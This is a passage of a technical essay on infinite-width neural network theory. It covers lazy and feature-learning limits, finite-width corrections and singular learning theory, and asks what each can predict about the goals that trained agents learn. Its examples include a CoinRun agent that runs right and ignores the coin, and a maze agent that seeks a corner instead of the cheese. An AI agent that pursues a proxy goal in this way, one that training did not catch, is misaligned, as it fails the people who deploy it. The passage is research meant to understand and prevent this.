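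Johnswentworth accepted the mathematics but doubted that it meant "no features". Researchers who study the insides of networks often find that a feature corresponds to a weighted combination of many units, and small changes in many units can add up. If each of $n$ units changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and we add the units with signs chosen so that their changes reinforce each other, the sum changes by about $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. The sum's starting value, which adds $n$ random terms, also has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, so the change is about as large as the starting value. With randomly chosen signs, the changes mostly cancel and the sum changes by only about 1.

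Interstice conceded that the exceptional combinations exist. Weighting each unit by its influence on the output gives one such combination, which must change because the output changes. Interstice suspected, but had not proved, that all the exceptions are of this kind. If so, a lazy network acquires internal directions that track its output, but we can learn little from them beyond what we can learn from the output.

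### Transfer in the lazy limit

The two also disagreed about transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task continues training on another, usually with much less data. This works very well in practice. Johnswentworth pointed out that the lazy theory seemed to explain how well networks do on their original task. If it could not also explain transfer, transfer would have to work for entirely different reasons, which seemed implausible. Besides, the second task usually has many solutions, and the starting point influences which one training reaches.

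Interstice agreed that the starting point matters but argued that this is the weakest possible form of transfer. A lazy network carries over its old outputs, which persist wherever the new data do not correct them. Transfer between two tasks that involve eyes helps only if the eyes correlate with the output in the same way in both, and reversing the sign of the second task's targets would make it harmful. Interstice also cited a comparison between ordinary networks and kernel regression with the same networks' tangent kernels. The kernels' accuracy was lower by 0.5 points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR images and 18 on part of the ImageNet collection. This moved johnswentworth moderately towards interstice's position.

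The post takes much of its case from Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, who prove the claim about transfer. Let $x_t(\xi)$ be the list of activities in the last hidden layer for input $\xi$ after $t$ training steps. A new last layer trained on top of these features depends on them only through the feature kernel

$$F_t(\xi,\zeta) = \frac{1}{n}\,x_t(\xi)\cdot x_t(\zeta).$$

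If we write $x_t = x_0 + \Delta x_t$ and expand the feature kernel, every term that involves $\Delta x_t$ vanishes in the lazy limit, because each entry of $\Delta x_t$ is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The kernel after pretraining is the same as at initialization, so pretraining has no effect. Yang and Hu show that this remains true if one fine-tunes the whole network or replaces the last layer with a new deep network. The only exception is keeping the old last layer, and even then the lazy limit did far worse than a feature-learning limit in their experiments.

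Interstice was also sceptical of the evidence from random networks that happen to fit the data, because conditioning an infinitely wide random network on the data leaves its hidden units unchanged too. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for one hidden layer: under lazy scaling, the input weights keep their initial distribution whatever the data. Chris Mingard, who led the earlier comparisons between trained and random networks, co-wrote the paper.

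### A limit in which hidden units move

The alternative changes one factor in the formula for a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x).$$

The factor in front is now $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each weight's gradient is of size $1/n$. We compensate by scaling the learning rate in proportion to $n$, so each weight moves by an amount of order one, however wide the network is. Moving one weight that far changes the output by about $1/n$, and moving $n$ of them changes it by an amount of order one. At width 10,000, a typical weight moves by about 1, compared with 0.01 in the lazy network.

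The output at initialization is also smaller, because a sum of $n$ random terms divided by $n$ has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the limit, every network therefore starts out computing zero. Atanasov and colleagues derive the same scaling from the output multiplier $\alpha$ of the previous section. With a suitably adjusted learning rate, the input to each hidden unit changes by about $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$. Choosing $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps this change at order one.

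The order of the units makes no difference to the output, so we can describe the whole network by the distribution of its neurons. Treat each neuron as a point $(a,w)$, and let $\mu_t$ be the distribution of these points at time $t$. In the limit,

$$f_t(x) = \int a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\,d\mu_t(a,w).$$

With squared loss, gradient descent gives a neuron at $(a,w)$ the velocity

$$v_t(a,w) = -\nabla_{(a,w)} \sum_j \big(f_t(x_j)-y_j\big)\,a\,\varphi(w\cdot x_j),$$

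and the distribution flows along these velocities like a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial t} = -\operatorname{div}(v_t\,\mu_t).$$

In the mean-field limit, each neuron responds to the others only through the network's current errors. The name comes from physics, where a particle among many responds to the average effect of the others. The lazy limit has a one-line solution because its kernel is fixed. In the mean-field limit, the errors change the neurons, which in turn change the errors, so there is usually no such formula.

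Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove two results about this flow. As the number of neurons $m$ grows, the neurons of a finite network follow the flowing distribution ever more closely. And if the flow settles down at all, it settles at a global minimum:

$$\lim_{m,t\to\infty} F(\mu_{m,t}) = \min_{\mu} F(\mu),$$

where $F$ is the loss plus an optional penalty on large weights, and the minimum covers every possible distribution of neurons. This is surprising, because the loss of a finite network can have many poor local minima in which gradient descent might get stuck.

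The theorem requires the loss to be a convex function of the network's output, as squared error is. Multiplying a neuron's weights by a constant must also multiply its contribution by a fixed power of that constant. For sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, this need hold only for the output weight. The initial neurons must also cover the space of possible neurons so thoroughly that no continuous path can pass between them, which requires infinitely many neurons. Roughly speaking, if the loss is not yet minimal, some kind of neuron would reduce it, and good coverage guarantees that the network has neurons of that kind whose contributions can grow.

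The theorem also assumes a regularity condition that is hard to check, and it assumes that the flow converges, which Chizat and Bach could not prove under interesting conditions. For ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero, the usual formula isn't smooth enough for the flow to be well defined, so the proof uses a modified one. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and does not give the width or training time that a real network would need.

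Small experiments suggest that the required width can be modest. Chizat and Bach generated data from a network with four neurons and trained other networks to match it. Networks with ten and a hundred neurons succeeded, but one with five failed. When they instead fixed a grid of neurons in advance and trained only the output weights, the number of neurons needed grew exponentially with the dimension. Networks whose neurons could move during training needed only slightly more than the minimum.

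This guarantees low loss but does not determine whether the flow reaches a coin-seeker or a right-runner, which depends on the path the neurons take.

### Maximal-update scaling in deep networks

With more than one hidden layer, one has to choose the scaling layer by layer. Yang and Hu study all rules of the form

$$W^l = n^{-a_l}\,w^l,\qquad w^l_{ij}\sim \mathcal N(0,\,n^{-2b_l}),\qquad \text{learning rate} = \eta\,n^{-c}.$$

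Here $W^l$ are the weights that layer $l$ uses, and $w^l$ are the numbers that training adjusts. If the learning rate is too high for the width, the output explodes, and if it is too low, the network never learns. For example, with the default scaling in PyTorch, a common software library, and a constant learning rate, the first training step changes the output by an amount proportional to $n$. The learning rate therefore has to shrink like $1/n$, and the resulting limit is lazy.

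Yang and Hu prove that every rule that avoids both problems has exactly one of two kinds of limit, a result they call the Dynamical Dichotomy. Suppose the activities in the last hidden layer change by about $n^{-r}$. If $r=0$, the network learns features. If $r>0$, its outputs follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel. The proof assumes tanh units or a smooth version of ReLU, plain gradient descent, and a number of steps that does not grow with the width.

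To get features in a deep network, we can take the standard scaling, divide the output by $\sqrt{n}$, and keep the learning rate constant. The middle layers then learn, but the first layer still barely moves, so its effective learning rate has to rise by a factor of $n$. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the result is

$$c=0,\qquad b_l=\tfrac12 \text{ for all } l,\qquad a_1=-\tfrac12,\quad a_2=\dots=a_L=0,\quad a_{L+1}=\tfrac12.$$

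The maximal-update parameterization, or µP, is the only scaling rule in its family under which every layer changes as much as it can without some quantity diverging as width grows. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. Engineers use µP mainly to tune hyperparameters on small models and reuse them on large ones, but here it matters because it defines an infinite-width limit.

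The µP limit rules out forecasting goals by comparing their prior probabilities, the method used in the previous section. In a feature-learning limit, every network starts as the zero function and computes one fully determined function after any given number of steps. Yang and Hu note that this is incompatible with a Bayesian interpretation. Without a range of functions to compare, a forecaster would have to follow training to its end to see which function it produces.

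They also point out, informally, that in a feature-learning limit, unlike in the lazy limit, the function a network computes does not determine how it will respond to further training. As an illustration, they compare two networks that output zero everywhere. One is a µP network at initialization, which changes at the next training step. The other is a ReLU network whose units all became stuck at zero during earlier training, so no further step will change it. The example is artificial, but it has an important consequence for learned goals. Knowing a system's behaviour on every possible input would not always be enough to predict what the next stage of training will do to it. We would also need to know about its internal features.

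### Following the features through training

Yang and Hu prove that, after any fixed number of training steps, a µP network's output on any input converges to a definite value as the width grows, and they give rules for calculating that value. Unlike Chizat and Bach's result, their theorems do not show that training succeeds. But the rules also apply to levels where the coin has moved, so in principle they can be used to make the off-distribution predictions that the question about goals requires.

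The feature-learning limit is very hard to calculate in practice. Yang and Hu could calculate it for real tasks because they used linear networks with one hidden layer, which at infinite width are equivalent to small finite ones. One task was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. American cities and states separated into different regions in the feature-learning limit, while the positions of words in the lazy limit were essentially random. This clearly shows the difference between the two limits, but only for very simple networks.

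Bordelon and Pehlevan took a different route to the same kind of limit. Their *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) uses a method from statistical physics to follow kernels instead of individual weights. For each hidden layer $\ell$, the theory tracks

$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\nu}(t,s) = \frac1n\,\varphi\big(h^\ell_\mu(t)\big)\cdot\varphi\big(h^\ell_\nu(s)\big),\qquad G^\ell_{\mu\nu}(t,s) = \frac1n\,g^\ell_\mu(t)\cdot g^\ell_\nu(s).$$

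Here $h^\ell_\mu(t)$ is the list of inputs to the layer's units when the network receives example $\mu$ at time $t$, and $g^\ell_\mu(t)$ measures how strongly the output depends on each unit. The first kernel measures how similarly the layer responds to two examples at two moments in training, and the second compares the training signals that flow backwards through the layer in the same way.

The case of one hidden layer shows how such equations work. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, write it as a pair of equations for a single typical neuron:

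$$h(x,t) = h_0(x) + \gamma\int_0^t \sum_\mu \Delta_\mu(s)\,\varphi'\big(h_\mu(s)\big)\,z(s)\,K(x,x_\mu)\,ds,$$

$$z(t) = z_0 + \gamma\int_0^t \sum_\mu \Delta_\mu(s)\,\varphi\big(h_\mu(s)\big)\,ds.$$

Each neuron has an input $h$ and an output weight $z$, which start at random values $h_0$ and $z_0$. $K$ is the similarity between the raw inputs, and $\Delta_\mu$ is the error signal on example $\mu$. $\gamma$ sets how far features move, and $\gamma\to0$ gives the lazy limit. The network's output is an average over all neurons, divided by $\gamma$: $f(x,t) = \langle z(t)\,\varphi(h(x,t))\rangle/\gamma$.

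In these self-consistent equations, the average over neurons determines the errors, and the errors determine how each neuron moves. Solving them means simulating a large sample of neurons and updating the average at every small step. This takes about as much computation as training a wide network, so the equations' value is in removing the chance details of a particular network.

The equations are much harder to solve for deeper networks. Training uses the weight matrix between two hidden layers both forwards, to compute the output, and backwards, to compute the gradient. A neuron's present state therefore depends on its whole history, and solving the equations requires the kernels for every pair of examples at every pair of times. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, each kernel has about $10^{12}$ entries per layer. Lauditi and colleagues call the deep theory quite complex and do their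 detailed work with one hidden layer. Atanasov and colleagues show a solution that correctly tracks the features in five layers of a network, but the network was linear and learned only two classes of CIFAR images. Nobody could solve these equations for a production language model, which trains on trillions of words.

### When features from one task help with another

Lauditi and colleagues apply the theory to training in two stages, the closest this mathematics comes to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. A network first trains on a source task with $P_1$ examples and feature-learning strength $\gamma_1$, then continues from the resulting weights on a target task with $P_2$ examples and strength $\gamma_2$. They use "fine-tuning" only for the case where the second stage is lazy ($\gamma_2\to0$), so the features learned on the source task stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning in the ordinary sense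 often changes features too.

The clearest results are for linear networks. The inputs have $D$ independent random components, and each task asks for a weighted sum of them, with weights $\beta_s$ for the source and $\beta_t$ for the target. If source data are unlimited, pretraining changes the kernel from plain similarity $x\cdot x'$ to

$$x^\top\Big[I + \frac{\chi}{D}\,\beta_s\beta_s^\top\Big]x',\qquad \chi = \sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}-1.$$

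$\chi$ measures how much more sensitive the network has become to differences between inputs along the direction that mattered for the source task. In a lazy network, $\chi$ is zero.

Let $\nu = P_2/D$ be the amount of target data, and let $\alpha$ be the alignment between the tasks, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A linear network trained on the target task alone has an error of $1-\nu$. With pretraining, the paper's formula simplifies to

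$$E = (1-\nu)\left[1-\alpha^2\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right)\right].$$

For example, when $\nu=0.2$ and $\chi=10$, the error without pretraining is 0.8. Pretraining reduces it to 0.09 when the tasks are identical and to 0.62 when their alignment is one half. Pretraining makes no difference when the tasks are unrelated.

The formula contains $\alpha^2$, so a target task that is the exact reverse of the source benefits just as much as an identical one. By interstice's argument, training on the source in the lazy limit would instead hurt performance on the reversed task, because a lazy network transfers its old answers. Transferring information about which input features matter, as a feature-learning network does, is much closer to how people normally think of learning about coins or doors.

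Lauditi and colleagues measure error on new examples of the target task, but the same kernel can also be applied to ambiguous data. Suppose that two cues of equal strength always agree during fine-tuning, and that pretraining has amplified only one of them, with $\chi=10$. Kernel regression divides the weight between the cues in proportion to their eigenvalues, which are 11 and 1. If the cues later conflict, the output follows the pretrained cue at about 83% of full strength. Without pretraining, the cues would cancel exactly. This is only a toy calculation, but it predicts behaviour off-distribution, and it suggests that pretrained features could determine which cue a network follows when the fine-tuning data don't distinguish between them.

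When source data are limited, the kernel also amplifies a random direction $g$, which reflects accidents of the source sample, and mixes it with the useful direction. If the target task aligns even slightly with $g$ (the paper uses an alignment of 0.1), pretraining can help when target data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful. The strengths of these effects depend on three constants that the paper does not solve for in general, and some of its curves use a guessed form for them.

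Very strong feature learning can also make transfer worse than training from scratch. As $\gamma_1$ grows without bound, the network keeps only one direction. With plentiful source data, the target error is then $1-\alpha^2$, however much target data there is. At an alignment of $\alpha = 0.8$, the error is 0.36, and training from scratch does better once $\nu$ exceeds 0.64.

The experiments with nonlinear networks gave broadly consistent results. Pretraining on 10,000 images from two CIFAR classes reduced the error on 200 images from two other classes at every value of $\gamma_2$ tested. The theory closely matched an actual network with 20,000 hidden units. When fine-tuning was lazy, stronger feature learning in pretraining helped most with few target images, and the advantage faded as their number grew.

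The order of tasks also mattered. Pretraining on a linear function helped the network learn a quadratic one, but pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not, because the network had learned complicated features that were unnecessary for the simpler task. Stronger feature learning in the second stage could also make the network forget more of what it learned in the first.

This seems to be the strongest evidence that infinite-width theory can be informative about learned goals. It describes quantitatively how an early stage of training shapes what a later stage produces, which the lazy limit cannot do. Still, the results cover only regression problems in networks with one hidden layer, and the exact formulas assume linear networks and inputs with no structure. An "amplified direction" in such a network is very different from a concept such as honesty in a language model.

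### Two defences of fixed features

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that the lack of feature learning is not what holds lazy networks back. An infinite set of random features contains every feature that training could have produced, so the last layer only has to select the good ones. The proof uses the same fluid picture as the mean-field limit. If $\rho(\omega)$ is the density of features of type $\omega$, $g_\omega(x)$ the value of such a feature and $M_\omega$ its output weight, then

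$$f(x) = \int \rho(\omega)\,g_\omega(x)\,M_\omega\,d\omega.$$

Training that moves features changes $\rho$. But the output depends only on the product $\rho M$, so if $\rho$ is positive everywhere, a suitable change in $M$ has exactly the same effect on the output.

This is correct about what an infinite network can represent, but it doesn't address interstice's point about density. With interstice's invented figures, raising the share of car detectors from 1 in $2^{50}$ to 1 in 15,000 would require multiplying their output weights by about 75 billion. Nothing makes gradient descent on the last layer favor this reweighting over the countless others that also fit the training data. Sernau replies that whenever some reweighting would reduce the loss, gradient descent will reduce it too. But that argument is about training loss, and the dispute over goals concerns networks that all have low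 training loss.

Sernau's experiment is more persuasive on a narrower point about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Sernau trained a six-layer transformer, the design behind modern language models, on web text with four versions of its feedforward blocks. A standard tangent-kernel version did worse than an ordinary block whose features were frozen. Neither could learn features within the block, so feature learning can't explain the difference. Sernau attributes it to the optimizer. The standard kernel approximates training with plain gradient descent, while most modern models use more sophisticated methods such as Adam. A kernel built to approximate Adam closely matched the frozen block.

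The optimizer therefore explains part of the gap that others had attributed to features. But testing the paper's subtitle, *Why Feature Learning Doesn't Matter as Much as You Think*, would require comparing the new kernel with the block with unfrozen features. Sernau expects the two to converge at infinite width and leaves this to future work. Sernau also changed only the feedforward blocks, so the rest of the transformer could presumably still learn features. Better optimizers also do not remove the distinction between the two limits. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam and again finds a neural tangent limit without feature learning alongside a maximal-update limit.

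In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) accept that individual units stop moving as the width grows, but argue that the layer as a whole still moves. They trained a network with two hidden layers on text, and the last hidden layer moved a distance of 4.9 from its starting point at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, although no single unit moved by more than about 0.1 on average. They also prove that the inner product between the layer's responses to two inputs changes during training.

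These results are compatible with those of Yang and Hu, because the two papers measure different things. If $n$ units each move by $1/\sqrt{n}$, the layer moves a distance of about 1. But the layer's vector of activities has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, so the relative change vanishes as $n$ grows. Only Yang and Hu divide the inner product by $n$. The proof by St-Arnaud and colleagues also uses a different limit, in which the last hidden layer keeps a finite width while the others become infinitely wide.

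The total distance also doubled as the width grew, when in a lazy network it should stay roughly constant. The average movement per unit rose from about 0.05 to 0.06, when it should have fallen by a factor of 1.7. This suggests that the networks were not in the lazy regime, or that the two training runs were not comparable.

St-Arnaud and colleagues fairly object that the Word2Vec experiment used a linear network with one hidden layer. They go too far in saying that Yang and Hu's theory also relies on linear units, since the Dynamical Dichotomy assumes nonlinear ones. They also suggest that a second hidden layer with ReLU units would let lazy features capture relations between words, because different words would then start out correlated. But each word enters the network as a separate symbol, equally unlike all the others, so their own formula gives every pair of different words the same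 initial correlation, $1/\pi$ or about 0.32. This correlation never changes in the lazy limit, so "queen" remains as similar to "Tuesday" as to "king".

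## The view that finite size changes the answer

Real networks have finite width and depth, and some researchers think their most important behaviour disappears when the width becomes infinite. The best-developed version of this view is in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book based on work with Boris Hanin. It uses a method from physics, treating the infinite-width network as a first approximation and calculating the leading correction to it.

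They begin by writing the output of the trained network as a series around the initial weights. Schematically, if $\Delta\theta$ is the distance that the weights move,

$$f(x,\theta_0+\Delta\theta) = f + \Delta\theta\,\frac{df}{d\theta} + \frac12(\Delta\theta)^2\,\frac{d^2f}{d\theta^2} + \dots$$

The lazy limit keeps only the first two terms. At finite width the others contribute too, and every term is random because the initial weights are random. Roberts and Yaida therefore expand the probability distribution of the trained function $f^*$ in powers of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width:

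$$p(f^*) = p_0(f^*) + \frac{p_1(f^*)}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the Gaussian distribution of the lazy limit. Calculating $p_1$ requires the second and third derivatives of the output, and higher derivatives matter only at order $1/n^2$. A single network differs from the limit by about $1/\sqrt n$, but the expansion is in powers of $1/n$ because it describes averages and spreads over many random initializations.

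The second derivative lets the kernel respond to data. If the output curves as a function of the weights, its slopes change as the weights move, and the kernel is made of slopes. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\Theta(x,x')}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i e_i\big[C(x;x',x_i)+C(x';x,x_i)\big],\qquad C(x;x',x'') = \sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial\theta_p\,\partial\theta_q}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x'')}{\partial\theta_q},$$

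where $e_i$ is the network's error on training example $i$. In the lazy limit $C$ vanishes. At finite width, the errors can make two inputs more or less similar in the network's eyes, which is a modest form of feature learning. The final function also comes to depend on the details of the learning algorithm, as it does in practice.

Supporters of the expansion recommended it to alignment researchers in 2022. They pointed out that it answers an objection to the lazy limit, which is that one well-chosen step can take the network to the end of training, because the corrected formula sums over many steps. It also describes the trained network as a regression on "effective features", which might be better objects for interpretability research than individual neurons, although there are about as many of them as there are weights. By analogy with programming, the supporters argued that most interpretability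 research tries to read the program that one trained model runs, while a theory of an architecture would describe the language in which all such programs are written. If that language could not express a search over plans, no training data could give the network a learned goal in the internal sense. Nobody has such a result, and the supporters acknowledged that the theory would first have to cover transformers.

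Like the lazy limit, the expansion gives a formula for the output on any input, including levels where the coin has moved, but the formula is an approximation with an estimated error, not a theorem. Roberts and Yaida chose not to print their experimental checks. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) have since checked part of the theory in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. Their first-order corrections to the kernel's statistics match those of sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

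### The ratio of depth to width

The size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width, $L/n$, because random errors compound from layer to layer. Suppose each layer multiplies the strength of a signal by a random factor with an average of one and a variance of $c/n$. After $L$ layers, the average squared strength has grown by a factor of $(1+c/n)^L$, which is about $e^{cL/n}$.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove a result of this form for the kernel at initialization:

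$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2} \simeq e^{5L/n},\qquad \frac{\mathbb E[\Delta\Theta(x,x)]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]} \simeq \frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n}.$$

The first formula measures how much the kernel varies between random starts. In the second, $\Delta\Theta$ is the change in the kernel after one training step on the input $x$, per unit of learning rate, and $n_0$ is the number of components in the input. Here $\simeq$ means equality up to constant factors.

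For a network with 100 layers and width 10,000, $L/n$ is 0.01 and $e^{5L/n}$ is about 1.05. If the unknown constants were one, the kernel would typically vary between random starts by about 23% of its average. For 100 layers and width 500, $L/n$ is 0.2, the exponential is about 2.7, and the variation is about 130% of the average. No single kernel describes this narrower network, even before training. Its first training step also changes the kernel, relative to the kernel's size, about 50 times as much as the wider network's first step does, although the network is only 20 times narrower.

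Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes by the ratio of depth to width, $L/n$. When $L/n$ is close to zero, the infinite-width description is decent. When it is small but not negligible, adding the first finite-width correction makes the description accurate. When it is large, the network is chaotic and the expansion is useless. Hanin and Nica add that networks in this last regime are also hard to train, and conjecture that there is a useful middle regime of "weak feature learning".

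The theorem covers only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Hanin and Nica leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image. Residual networks have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, as do transformers. Roberts and Yaida, who also concentrate on fully connected networks, show that these shortcuts allow larger ratios of depth to width, so the figures above do not carry over directly to a language model.

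A single narrow layer can also cause most of the deviation from the infinite-width limit. When layers differ in width, Hanin and Nica replace $L/n$ with the sum of $1/n_\ell$ over the layers. In a network with 99 layers of width 10,000 and one of width 50, the narrow layer contributes about twice as much to this sum as the other 99 combined. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, deviate from the limit sooner. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) cites a result that their deviations build up over about $\sqrt n$ steps, compared with about $n$ layers in a fully connected network. At width 10,000, that is on the order of 100 steps.

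It is less clear whether these corrections change the function the network learns on average. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. For fully connected networks, the main effect of finite width is to multiply the whole kernel by one number. That number cancels out of the kernel regression formula $\Theta(x,X)H^{-1}y$, so, noise aside, the average prediction stays the same and only the spread around it changes. If infinitely wide networks of this type ran past the coin on average, finite ones would too. In convolutional networks the correction has more structure, and the average prediction can change substantially. Agents that see a screen, the most important case here, usually use convolutional networks, so finite width may still change what they learn on average.

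### The geometry of good solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, studies a network of fixed size as the amount of data grows, whereas the lazy and mean-field theories usually fix the data and let the width grow. The important property of a solution is then how many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well.

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own. For small $\varepsilon$, this volume shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if a network has one weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2$, the loss is below 0.0001 when $w$ is within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is $w^4$, $w$ only has to be within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. The coefficient is 1/2 in the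 first case and 1/4 in the second. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that the data have to determine its weights less precisely.

Suppose we choose the weights by Bayesian inference from $P$ examples. The probability of ending up in a region around the solution $w$ is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F(w) = P\,L_P(w) + \lambda(w)\log P + \text{smaller terms}$$

and $L_P$ is the average loss on the examples. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Because $P$ grows faster than $\log P$, accuracy eventually wins, but a simple, less accurate solution can be more probable until then.

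Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the formula to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. The proof assumes that no episode can turn out better than the best expected result from its starting position, which holds, for instance, in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy. A simple policy then gives way to a better and more complex one at about the sample size $P^*$ that satisfies

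$$\frac{P^*}{\log P^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the better policy and $\Delta G$ is the regret it saves per episode.

In the earlier maze example, a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the corner. Suppose a cheese-seeker's coefficient is 10 higher than a corner-seeker's, and the corner-seeker loses 0.5 of reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 2% of levels, $\Delta G$ is 0.01 and the switch to the cheese-seeker comes after about 9,100 episodes. At 0.2%, it comes after about 117,000. This fits Koch and colleagues' finding that agents skipped the coin less often as the share of varied levels rose. It also suggests why the training objective might matter, since rare levels have little effect on an average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that approximately maximizing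 average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, while minimizing the worst-case expected regret cannot.

In the original CoinRun levels, the two goals earn the same reward, so $\Delta G$ is zero. The formula then predicts that the goal with the lower coefficient is more probable, and that its advantage grows like $P^{\Delta\lambda}$. More levels of the same kind would therefore make the simpler goal even more probable. Under the random-network prior described earlier, the odds between two goals that fit would stay fixed. But predicting which goal training will produce would require the coefficients of both solutions, and researchers estimate a coefficient by sampling weights around a solution they already have.

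Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction that learning proceeds in stages. They used a simplified version of the mouse maze, an open square of 11 by 11 cells. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They trained the agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers, using a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

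At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the estimated coefficient rose. In the first stage the coefficient was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs. During the last stage it slowly fell in every run while the agent's behaviour barely changed, so the coefficient also reflects how the weights encode a policy. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have looked like a corner-seeker, even though most of its training levels rewarded seeking the cheese.

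Elliott and colleagues emphasize that training does not necessarily produce the agent that maximizes reward, because it trades performance against simplicity. Two of them had already helped to explain at more length why this matters for safety, in *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). That paper argues that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data may be much simpler than the intended behaviour. Training could then settle on the shortcut even if the intended behaviour alone fit the data best. Ordinary tests, like CoinRun's training levels, might not reveal the difference. The paper concludes that aligning a system through its training data requires understanding how the data shape its internal structure.

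This mechanism is plausible, but the mathematics concerns Bayesian inference, while the systems in question learn by gradient descent. Both papers acknowledge that the link is unproven. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to a memorizing one with a higher coefficient, as the theory predicts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes similar stages in a small language model, which learned common word pairs before it began to form the components that continue a repeated sequence.

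Applying the theory to stages also raises a technical problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, but in a simple solvable model of stagewise learning the plateaus lie at saddle points, where the loss can still decrease in some directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have so far matched transitions to known events after training, and have not predicted one in advance.

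Singular learning theory's guarantee covers which solution a Bayesian learner prefers given the training distribution, but not what that solution does outside that distribution. *Math for AI safety* lists a predictive theory of off-distribution behaviour as an open problem and illustrates it with the choice between "move right" and "go to the coin".

### When extra width hurts

If finite size is valuable in itself, making a network wider should sometimes make it worse. This is hard to test because a wider network can also represent more functions. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) removed this complication in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* by studying deep Gaussian processes. These are layered models in which each unit is a flexible random function, so a model of any width can represent almost any function.

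"The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks" (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) proves that a deep Gaussian process converges to an ordinary single-layer Gaussian process as it becomes wider. It loses the ability to learn from the data which inputs to treat as similar, and gains nothing in return. In one example, a model of width 1 fitted a sudden step in the data well, but the infinitely wide version could not. On six small regression datasets, the best width was usually 1 or 2 for deep Gaussian processes and between 8 and 16 for Bayesian neural networks.

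Ordinary networks showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Residual networks with 8 and 14 layers were most accurate on CIFAR images at widths of about 500 to 1,000. But the effect depended on a sizeable penalty on large weights. When the penalty was very small, wider networks did no worse in tests on handwritten digits. Pleiss and Cunningham state that their findings do not apply to infinite-width limits without a fixed kernel. Their paper is best read as an early demonstration of what is lost in the lazy limit. It measures accuracy on new examples from the same source, so it contains no evidence about goals.

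### A theory without a limit

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoid the choice of limit by working with the empirical kernel of one actual network as it changes during training. Let $u_S$ be the list of outputs on the training set and $u_Q$ the list of outputs on any other set of inputs. If $J_S$ and $J_Q$ are the tables of slopes of these outputs with respect to the weights, and $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the training outputs, then with very small steps

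$$\frac{du_S}{dt} = -J_S J_S^{\top} g,\qquad \frac{du_Q}{dt} = -J_Q J_S^{\top} g.$$

Both equations contain $J_S^\top g$, the direction in which training moves the weights. Some patterns of training error may never move the weights, so they cannot affect the output on any other input. Litman and Guo call the space of such patterns the reservoir and the remaining space the signal channel. A network can do well on new data despite noisy labels if most of the noise ends up in the reservoir.

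For squared loss they prove that the change in the other outputs is an exact linear function of the change in the training outputs:

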